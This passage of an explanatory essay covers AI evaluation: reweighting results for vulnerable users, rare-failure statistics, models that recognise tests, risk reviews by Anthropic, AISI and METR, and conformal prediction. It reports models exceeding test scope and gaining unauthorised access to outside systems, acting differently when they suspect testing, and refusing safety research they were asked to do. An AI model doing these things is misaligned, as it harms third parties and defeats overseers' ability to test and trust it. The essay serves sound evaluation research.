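| GPT-5, health | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5, finance | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |

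The instructions built in some of this pattern by allowing the judge to subtract a point for users with high vulnerability and add one for users with low vulnerability. That alone could explain the higher scores for low-vulnerability users. It probably doesn't fully explain the lower scores for high-vulnerability users, because even if the judge had subtracted the point every time, a drop of about 1.1 points would remain in health and 0.8 in finance. The researchers did not check the judge against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

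In one very convincing example from the paper, a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia asks the question about losing weight. The answer tells her to eat less, weigh herself once or twice a week and measure her waist. It advises people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end. This advice would be sensible for many people, but it could easily cause her to relapse.

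Kempermann and colleagues' financial example is weaker. A delivery driver who earns $18,000 a year and owes $3,500 on credit cards asks what to do with a small inheritance. They consider the answer harmful because its first step is to put the money in savings, where it would earn about 4% while his debt costs him more than 20%. But the answer's next step is to pay off expensive debt. At those rates, each month's delay would cost him around $47, which is a meaningful amount on his income but not a disaster.

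### Why more context in the prompt did not close the gap

Users often mention some of their circumstances when they ask for advice. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from a person's profile to the question and collected new answers. They chose these facts using two rankings of the 14 facts in the profiles. Professionals ranked the facts by their importance for safe advice, and regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

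With five facts in the prompt, the score for high-vulnerability users rose from about 3 to almost 4. The added context had a fairly large effect in finance, where the gap between the judge's two ratings fell from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9, although the researchers describe the effect of context as minimal. In health, the gap fell from just over 2 points to 1.3–1.4. The remaining gap in finance is about the same size as the one for low-vulnerability users (0.7–0.8), so it may have little to do with vulnerability, but the remaining gap in health is clearly larger.

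Better choices by users would not have helped much, because users and professionals mostly chose the same facts. On average, their top fives shared 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance. But both groups ranked the facts for a topic in general, and the facts most important to people on average may not be the ones that matter for one person. Kempermann and colleagues thought the delivery driver might also struggle with terms such as "CD ladder" because he knows little about technology. Technical literacy was not in the top five for any topic, so the prompts with five facts never mentioned it.

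A model may also have a fact about the user and still fail to adapt its advice. The experiment had no prompt with all 14 facts, so it can't separate this failure from missing information. It used single messages, whereas a chatbot that asks questions or remembers earlier conversations could get more information about the user.

### Three causes, and what reweighting can repair

A deployment may have a different mix of cases from the test. If that is the only difference, an evaluator can reweight the test results by case type, as with the clinic's routine and atypical queries. But a general benchmark often has no results for some of the types that matter.

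*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui et al., 2025) measured the fairness of eight models on 12 datasets from nine areas of use, and found that a model could be fair in one area and biased in another. On a scale where 1 is best, GPT-4.1 scored 0.68 in recruitment but 0.10 on one of the mental health datasets. Even within medicine, DeepSeek V3 scored 0.62 on one dataset and 0.08 on another. An evaluator with only recruitment results could not reweight them to predict a model's fairness in mental health.

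Mekky and colleagues also weighted the areas by how much harm a biased answer could do, and reported that this changed the ranking considerably, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place to fifth in their table. But the "unweighted" scores in that table match the models' scores on the bias test BBQ alone. A plain average of all 12 datasets already puts GPT-4.1 fifth, and weighting by harm swaps only two pairs of models with close scores. The table is therefore stronger evidence against relying on BBQ than for weighting by harm.

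The correct behaviour for the same input may also differ between the test and the deployment. In the medical trial, one chatbot told a participant in the UK to call Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. That advice would be correct under an Australian answer key, and no reweighting of the test results would reveal the problem for British users. An evaluator can sometimes keep the original responses and regrade them for the new users, as Kempermann and colleagues did.

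Once the evaluator has grades for each type of user, reweighting works again. Suppose that 60% of an app's users have low vulnerability, 30% medium and 10% high. GPT-5's health answers would average 0.6 × 5.36 + 0.3 × 4.54 + 0.1 × 3.03 = 4.9. For a charity whose users are 10% low, 20% medium and 70% high, the average would be 3.6. The score for a generic user is 5.1 in both cases.

Finally, the people relying on a test may care about an outcome it didn't measure. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Abaluck and colleagues of health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers preferred the notes they wrote with a language model's help, but the model did not make them better at deciding which patients to test. Reweighting the workers' opinions can't show whether those decisions improved, so the evaluator needs data on the decisions or good evidence that opinions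 predict them.

Reweighting the original test results could not have predicted any of the 61-point drop in the medical trial. The models and the participants worked on the same ten scenarios, so the mix of illnesses was the same. The original test included none of the participants' messages or conversations, so it had no results on them to weight more heavily. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference between prepared cases and patients' own accounts the "preformulation gap". The rest of the drop came from measuring the participants' answers instead of the models'.

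## Alignment tests, rare failures and models that recognise a test

In the medical trial, chatbot users named the wrong conditions about two times in three, so a few hundred answers per chatbot were enough to reveal the problem. Tests of *alignment* (how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend) often look for behaviour that may occur once in a million uses or never. A coding agent that does 9,999 tasks well and sabotages the next one has a success rate of 99.99%, but the sabotaged task mostly determines whether anyone should have used it.

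Researchers disagree about how much of the danger from AI comes from such exceptions. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that current AIs do roughly what people intend on the vast majority of inputs. RohanS also believes that even if this stayed true of all future AIs, misalignment would have more than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe because of what they might do on the remaining inputs. In a reply, Owen Cotton-Barratt guesses that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals. Ordinary tests have a decent chance of catching such an AI if it behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, but a much smaller chance of catching the kind that worries RohanS.

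### The rule of three

Suppose an evaluator runs $n$ independent trials, each with a chance $p$ of failure, and sees no failures. The probability of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, or about 10,000 failures in ten million uses.

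The true failure rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. A model that fails once in a million uses would pass a 3,000-trial test 99.7% of the time and then fail about ten times in ten million uses. The evaluator would need 30 million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one expected failure in ten million uses.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 trials are 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, they provide about as much information about new scenarios as 30 trials, so the bound is about 10%.

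The grader also has to notice the failures, and if it catches only half of them, the bound doubles. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard it can be to notice failures. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had left out some transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents but no others as severe.

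Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because the wider scan flagged only 2% of its transcripts for signs of internet access. The first rate is more relevant to someone deciding whether to give a model internet access.

### When the trials do not come from deployment

The rule of three gives a bound only for the population that the trials came from. Suppose 1% of a coding agent's real tasks give it access to an employer's passwords, and none of the 3,000 trials did. The trials limit the failure rate to 0.1% on the other 99% of tasks, but they set no limit at all on the 1%. The overall rate could be as high as

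$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 100\% \approx 1.1\%,$$

or about 110,000 failures in ten million uses. Running more trials of the same kind would shrink only the first term.

A test can also produce many more failures than ordinary use would. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic ships with its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

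If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for that rate is roughly 11% to 35%. This applies only to that challenge under those conditions, and would be a very poor forecast of how often a Claude model does this when someone uses it to edit letters. But even a single such run would refute the claim that the model never does this. If none of the 43 runs had failed, the upper bound on the rate would still have been about 7%.

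### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass-or-fail count doesn't measure how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each query's *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of about 0.1%, but a single attempt would probably look safe.

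The method converts each probability to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and asks what share $S(\psi)$ of queries score above a given level. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores this share roughly follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest-scoring queries in the test. To forecast the worst query in a deployment of $n$ queries, they extend the line to the point where $S = 1/n$.

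It follows that $-\ln p$ for the worst query shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to 3.9, so the worst query in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 2%. A test of the 1,000 queries with one reply each would almost certainly have shown no failures.

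To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

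The average error over all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Most of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. A developer who wants to know whether a risk is one in a million or one in a billion should still be careful with a single forecast.

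Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but doesn't count other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term anywhere in them. Their forecasts of whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time.

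Jones and colleagues also tried the method on misaligned choices. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model, and tested how the same model answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power under those prompts. On questions where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

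The method needs far fewer queries than the rule of three, but both assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small beta release, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The method also needs test queries that come close to producing the bad behaviour. If a model behaves badly only when it has access to passwords, and no test query gives it any, the ten highest scores contain no information about that behaviour. The experiments used models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations and deployments at most a thousand times larger than the tests, so the accuracy figures may not hold for billions of queries to a current model.

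### The same disposition, different behaviour

Even a test built from realistic queries can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. It can be interpreted as a possible failure of measurement invariance, with test and deployment as the two groups, though the literature on alignment testing mostly describes the problem in other terms. AISI's researchers, for instance, write that awareness "could invalidate the relationship between evaluation and deployment".

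Suppose a model causes harm at a rate $h_0$ when it treats a situation as real and $h_1$ when it treats it as a test. If it takes a share $r_g$ of situations in setting $g$ for tests, its rate of harm there is

$$H_g = (1-r_g)\,h_0 + r_g\,h_1.$$

Suppose a model causes harm in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real ($h_0$) and in none of those it takes to be tests ($h_1$). If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, its rate of harm is 0.2% in testing and 1.9% in use, even though its disposition, described by $h_0$ and $h_1$, is the same in both settings.

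Comparisons between models have the same problem. An older model with the same $h_0$ and $h_1$ that recognised only half the tests would show a rate of 1%. The newer model would look five times as safe, but it would be no safer when it treats a situation as real.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. The test scores would be the same either way, but only improved training would give users much reason to expect better behaviour outside the tests.

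Recognising a test could also make a model look worse than it is, if the model takes less care when it thinks nothing is real. That carelessness would be dangerous whenever the model was mistaken. In all four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, Claude had been told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

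### Comparing test transcripts with real use

In April 2026, AISI published *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues of whether models can distinguish AISI's tests from real work. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also simulated the user and the results of the assistant's tools.

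The researchers built the simulation on Petri, an open-source testing tool. They found Petri's own transcripts often unrealistic, so they copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

To check how realistic the simulation was, they took logs of AISI staff using Claude Code for ordinary work, had a language model summarise the tasks, and ran those tasks again in the simulation. This gave them real and simulated transcripts of similar work. They then showed a model one of each and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation.

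Of the three Claude models in this comparison, the pre-release Opus 4.5 did best. It picked the simulated transcript 62% of the time, while the other two did worse than guessing. This is good evidence that the simulation looks realistic on ordinary coding tasks. The evidence is strongest for Sonnet 4.5, which had produced both kinds of transcript. The other two models compared their own simulated work with real work by Sonnet 4.5, so differences in style could have affected their answers.

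On the sabotage scenarios, all three Claude models could still distinguish the tests from real use. In their explanations, the models often mentioned that the test situations were more sensitive than the real ones. Souly and colleagues therefore separate awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, such as an implausible tool result, from awareness that comes from the task itself. They think their simulation has mostly dealt with the first kind for these models, but not the second.

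A test can still measure the rate of harm correctly when the task itself makes the model suspect a test. If the model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, $r_g$ and the rate of harm are the same in both settings. For example, if the model with an $h_0$ of 2% suspects a test in 40% of sensitive research tasks in both settings, its rate of harm is 1.2% in both. Souly and colleagues say this holds if the evaluation and the deployment have the same distribution of tasks. They add that deployed models probably don't yet do many of the high-stakes tasks in their evaluation.

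Their data can't show whether that condition holds. The real transcripts were all of ordinary work, so when a model recognised a sabotage scenario, it could have been reacting to the task, the environment or both. A better comparison would use real transcripts of sensitive safety research, which an AI company might supply from its internal use.

Models also raised the possibility of a test without being asked. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without a reasoning step and 17.1% with one, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures are a rough guide to how awareness affects behaviour, because a model often mentioned a test and then carried on as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so this may mean very little.

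The study found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. A grading model flagged a few runs, and the researchers read a subset of these and judged them false alarms. But Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, describing it as inappropriate, and a refusal is weak evidence about what a model would do if it accepted the work. Souly and colleagues call their results initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage, and say they might not catch a model that sabotages only when it is confident of going unnoticed.

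### Judging a claim that the risk is low

An AI company has to combine evidence like this into an overall judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. The report treats *pervasive* severe misalignment separately from *context-dependent* severe misalignment, which appears only in some circumstances.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have unknown pervasive misalignment, and defends this claim over about twelve pages with evidence from earlier models, the training process and alignment tests. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and does so in about two pages. Average behaviour is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second. The report's limitations include the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic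 believes, and that context-dependent misalignment is more harmful and harder to find than it believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

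That last doubt greatly weakens a favourable result. Suppose a set of methods classifies 95% of low-risk models and 60% of high-risk models as low-risk. Someone who began with even odds should be only about 61% confident that a model is low-risk after that result, since 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60) is about 0.61.

An earlier METR review shows how a good record can depend on what people have found so far. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment assessment, but it still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. One of the four incidents of unauthorised access had involved an early version of the model in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. It happened in a test rather than in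 public use, so it doesn't contradict METR's reason, but nobody could have considered it in March.

Monitoring models during real work avoids the problem of unrealistic scenarios, and Anthropic's report describes automated monitoring of its models' internal use. Examples left out of the public version of the report made Jurkovic and colleagues think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

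The review was fairly light. The reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days earlier, says that the company has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, which Jurkovic and colleagues did not have.

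More access would help METR more than it would help outsiders, who still couldn't check METR's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much underlying evidence as possible, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but she notes that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

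METR's main reason for accepting the claim is that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. If that is right, no unusual input will make it cause one, so the argument, unlike a count of test failures, covers cases that nobody tested. But it depends on the capability tests being right, and Anthropic lists hidden capabilities among the report's limitations. It also has to be made again for each more capable model.

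## Statistical limits on guarantees for single cases

METR's argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe also applies to inputs nobody has tested. No such argument can rule out a wrong diagnosis, so a patient can rely only on the model's record with other people. Statisticians have worked out quite precisely what that record can guarantee.

A *marginal guarantee* holds on average over all cases, while a *conditional guarantee* holds for a stated kind of case or, at the extreme, for each individual case. Much of the theory on these guarantees concerns *conformal prediction*, a method that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s.

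### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a clinic has a model that gives a probability to each of 50 possible diagnoses. In the common "split" version of the method, the clinic does the following:

1. It sets aside $n$ past patients whose correct diagnoses it knows and whose records played no part in training the model. These are the calibration cases.
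2. It gives each of them a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. It chooses an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, as its threshold.
4. For a new patient, it scores all 50 diagnoses in the same way and lists those at or below the threshold.

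With 99 calibration patients and an $\alpha$ of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the list for a new patient contains every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

The new patient's own score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This requires the patients to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. Write $X$ for the patient's details, $Y$ for the correct diagnosis and $C(X)$ for the list. As Sun (2022), in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, shows in a short proof, the chance that the list contains the correct diagnosis, called its *coverage*, satisfies

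$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(Y \in C(X)) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, but a bad model will produce long lists.

### What 90% on average allows

The probability in that formula is an average over patients. If the list always contains the correct diagnosis for nine patients in ten and never for the tenth, coverage is still the promised 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right 95% of the time overall but never for patients under 25. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) describes a hypothetical method with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, and notes that both groups could object to the 5%.

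Average coverage limits how many inputs can have poor coverage. If at most 10% of all lists fail, the list can fail more than half the time on fewer than 20% of inputs, because a larger share would push the total above 10%. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, gives the general rule that coverage is at least $1-\alpha/\delta$ on a share of at least $1-\delta$ of inputs. With $\alpha$ at 10%, at least half of inputs have coverage of 80% or more. The rule guarantees nothing for the worst tenth of inputs, and a patient can't use it to find out which group they are in.

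Colombo also derives a tighter rule that uses how much coverage varies between inputs, but this variation is hard to measure. In the experiments, Colombo estimated coverage at each input from its nearest neighbours, using only about eight for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. If coverage were exactly 95% everywhere, chance alone would give these estimates a variance of about 0.006. The reported variances were 0.007 to 0.008, so they may mostly be noise.

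### Why no method can promise 90% for every input

The patient would prefer a guarantee of the form

$$P(Y \in C(x) \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee, for each individual input, that its prediction set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. This holds when the method has finite data, makes no assumptions about the data's distribution, and takes a continuous input, so that no exact value has a positive probability of recurring. If the answer is a number, the prediction interval must have infinite expected length. If the answer comes from a finite list, every possible answer must be in the set with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. With 50 possible diagnoses and a 90% guarantee, a clinic's prediction sets would contain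 at least 45 diagnoses on average.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) rederives the result from the classical theory of hypothesis tests. It compares any such method with one that ignores the patient, listing all 50 diagnoses 90% of the time and none the other 10%. On average, the first method's lists can't be shorter than the second's.

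The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, compares our world with a hypothetical one. For any exact input $x$ and any diagnosis, say gout, the second world is just like ours except that one patient in a billion has exactly the details $x$, and all of these patients have gout. A clinic with 1,000 calibration patients would have about a one-in-a-million chance of having seen any of them, so its data would almost certainly look the same in both worlds. The guarantee has to hold in the second world, so the list for $x$ there must include gout at least 90% of the time. Since the clinic can't tell from its data which world it is in, the list must include gout almost as often in ours. The difference shrinks to nothing as these patients are made rarer, so the list must include gout at least 90% of the time in our world too. The same argument applies to the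 other 49 diagnoses.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models, because text is not continuous and any prompt could recur. The textbook shows that when there are finitely many inputs, calibrating on each one separately can give a guarantee for every input. But for an input that never occurred in the calibration data, this method has to list every possible answer. Most long prompts are new, so in practice a user would be no better off.

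The other way out is to make assumptions. In ordinary linear regression with normally distributed errors, the textbook prediction interval has the right coverage at every input, as Tibshirani and colleagues point out, provided that the model is correct. A weaker assumption is that similar inputs have similar distributions of answers. Under a version of this, *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) derives an error in coverage of order

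$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{s/(2s+d)},$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $s$ measures smoothness. With $s=1$, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and about 4,000 times as much in ten. A medical query has far more than ten relevant features, and a small change such as adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer.

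### Every subgroup above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. An easy way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors (0.5% of cases) fell within a single tenth of the population, the error rate there would be 5%. In general, an overall error rate of at most $\alpha\delta$ guarantees an error rate of at most $\alpha$ in every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction $\delta$ of the population.

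Their main theorem is that, for continuous inputs, essentially no method can do better than this. "Every subgroup" includes ones that nobody would think of, such as the tenth of patients whose outcomes turned out to be the strangest. That group counts as a subgroup because, when each patient's details are unique, some set of details matches exactly those patients.

A stricter guarantee makes predictions less precise, and how much less depends heavily on how the model fails. If its errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for everyone, a 99.5% interval is about 43% wider than a 95% one. A doctor who would have forecast a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg would have to say 9 to 16, which many patients would accept. Much more precision is lost when a model is usually very accurate but occasionally useless. If its predictions are useless for 1% of patients, a clinic can meet a 95%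 guarantee without covering any of them, but to meet a 99.5% guarantee it has to cover at least half of them, perhaps by adding dozens of diagnoses to everyone's list.

### Groups named in advance, and their price in data

Guarantees are much easier to obtain if the clinic names the groups beforehand. It can sort its calibration patients into groups, such as age bands, and run the procedure separately in each. Vovk proved that every group then gets its own guarantee, and Lei and Wasserman proved the same for small regions of the input space.

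For 90% coverage, a group needs at least nine calibration patients. With only eight, step 3 of the procedure asks for the ninth-lowest of eight scores, so the list has to include every diagnosis. But nine is enough only on average over all the calibration sets that the clinic might have drawn. It has just one set, and an unlucky one can make the threshold too low. Suppose the clinic wants to be 95% confident that its error rate in a group is at most 10%, and aims for 5% to leave a margin. Vovk's simplest formula requires

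$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2\,(0.10-0.05)^2} \approx 600$$

calibration patients in that group. His more exact version, which uses the binomial distribution, reduces this to 61.

Recruiting 61 patients is feasible for one group, but each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. Ten attributes, such as pregnant or not and diabetic or not, make 1,024 groups and require about 62,000 patients, even if the clinic recruits exactly 61 for each. Twenty attributes require about 64 million. The 95% confidence also applies to each group separately, so about 50 of the 1,024 groups could have error rates above 10%. Within each group, the guarantee still covers only the average error rate.

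### Overlapping groups and multicalibration

Separate calibration requires each patient to be in exactly one group, whereas real groups overlap. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, show that most of the weaker guarantees in the literature have a common form. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the error rate at input $x$, and let $f$ be a function that gives each input a weight of zero or more. The requirement is

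$$E\big[f(X)\,(\alpha(X)-\alpha)\big] \le 0 \quad \text{for every } f \text{ in a chosen class } \mathcal{F}.$$

If $f$ is 1 for pregnant patients and 0 for everyone else, this limits the average error rate among pregnant patients. Using only the function that is always 1 gives the marginal guarantee, and using every possible function gives the impossible guarantee. Researchers in algorithmic fairness call conditions like this *multiaccuracy*. A related condition, *multicalibration*, requires a model's stated probabilities to match how often it is right within each group, so about 70% of the answers given a 70% probability of being right should be right. According to Lee and Ren, a method by Gibbs and colleagues achieves the coverage guarantee for any finite collection of groups, including overlapping ones.

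A guarantee for each of two groups doesn't extend to the people in both. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with chest pain and 1,000 pregnant patients, with 50 patients in both groups. If the lists fail for all 50 of them and for 50 others in each group, coverage is 90% in each group but zero for pregnant patients with chest pain. The clinic can add the combination as a third group, but only if its staff think to do so and have the data.

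Lee and Ren's own method limits how unevenly the errors fall. In its main version, it keeps the root mean square of the error rates below $\alpha$, where each error rate is an average over a neighbourhood of similar inputs. Squaring penalises concentrated failure. If the lists always fail in one neighbourhood in ten and never in the others, the mean error rate is 10%, but the root mean square is 32%. Keeping the root mean square to 10% means that at most 1% of neighbourhoods can fail completely and at most 4% can have an error rate of 50% or more, compared with 10% and 20% under the marginal guarantee. The method needs no assumptions about the distribution and works with finite data. But it can't protect an unusual patient in a neighbourhood where most others do well, and someone has to define which inputs are similar. (*Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group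 Symmetries* (2026) develops similar guarantees for structured data.)

### The reference class problem

Even with unlimited data, someone would have to decide which group's success rate to use for a single case. A model could be right on 92% of all medical queries, 85% of queries about chest pain and 95% of queries from pregnant women, and all three rates would apply to a pregnant woman asking about chest pain. This is the *reference class problem*, which *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) traces to the logician John Venn and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), which draws on a 2007 paper by the philosopher Alan Hájek, adds that nobody can measure an individual's probability directly, because the event happens only once.

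Doctors already face this problem. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, notes that valid methods of predicting disease can give the same patient very different risk estimates because they use different risk factors. Each method can be accurate for the groups it defines, so checking the methods against group outcomes doesn't show which estimate the patient should believe.

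Narrowing the comparison group as far as possible may not give a stable risk estimate for a single case. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) considers the chance that a man called Sam will die within a year. As we match Sam with others on more characteristics, the group shrinks until only Sam is left, and there is little evidence that the death rate stabilizes along the way.

Dawid then starts from forecasts for individuals and tests them against what happens. In a place where it rains every other day, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is right on average but fails when tested on odd-numbered days alone. Dawid would therefore test forecasts on every subset of days that could be picked out using only the information the forecaster had. Any two forecasters who pass all these tests must eventually agree, which comes close to defining a correct individual probability. But the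 agreement holds only in the limit, so changing the forecast for any one day would not affect the test results. No method is guaranteed to pass all the tests, either. Multicalibration is a more practical version that tests only a limited list of subsets.

Dawid concludes that an individual risk always depends on the information used to estimate it, and that objective individual risks do not exist. He still thinks forecasts for individuals are useful if they have a good record and the forecaster explains what they mean. For an AI model, that means a claim that an answer is "90% likely to be right" should come with a description of the group of queries used to calculate the figure.

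### Running a model many times on one input

In Dawid's closest example to AI evaluation, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. We could estimate his chance of failing from his results in other exams or from other students' results in statistics, and the two estimates will usually differ. Item response theory combines both kinds of information. Karl's own failure rate over unlimited resits would be a better guide than either estimate, unless each result changed his confidence and so his chance of failing next time. In that case, his long-run failure rate would partly depend on early luck and would not be a good measure of his risk on the first attempt.

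Karl's problem doesn't arise for a language model with no memory between conversations, because the model can be run repeatedly on the same input. If the correct answer is known and the model gives it in 90 of 100 runs, the 95% interval for its success rate on that input is roughly 83% to 94%. This estimate requires no data from other inputs and no judgment about which inputs are similar. It also falls under an exception in Vovk's theorem that allows narrow predictions for an exact input that recurs often enough.

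Repeated runs therefore solve the reference class problem for one model on one input, but only for the randomness in its answers. They don't help much with the patient's question about chest pain, because nobody yet knows the correct answer. If 95 runs out of 100 give the same diagnosis, the model's success rate on that question is either about 95% or at most about 5%, and more runs won't show which. If the developer turns off random sampling, the model will give nearly the same answer every time, so its success rate will be close to 0% or 100%.

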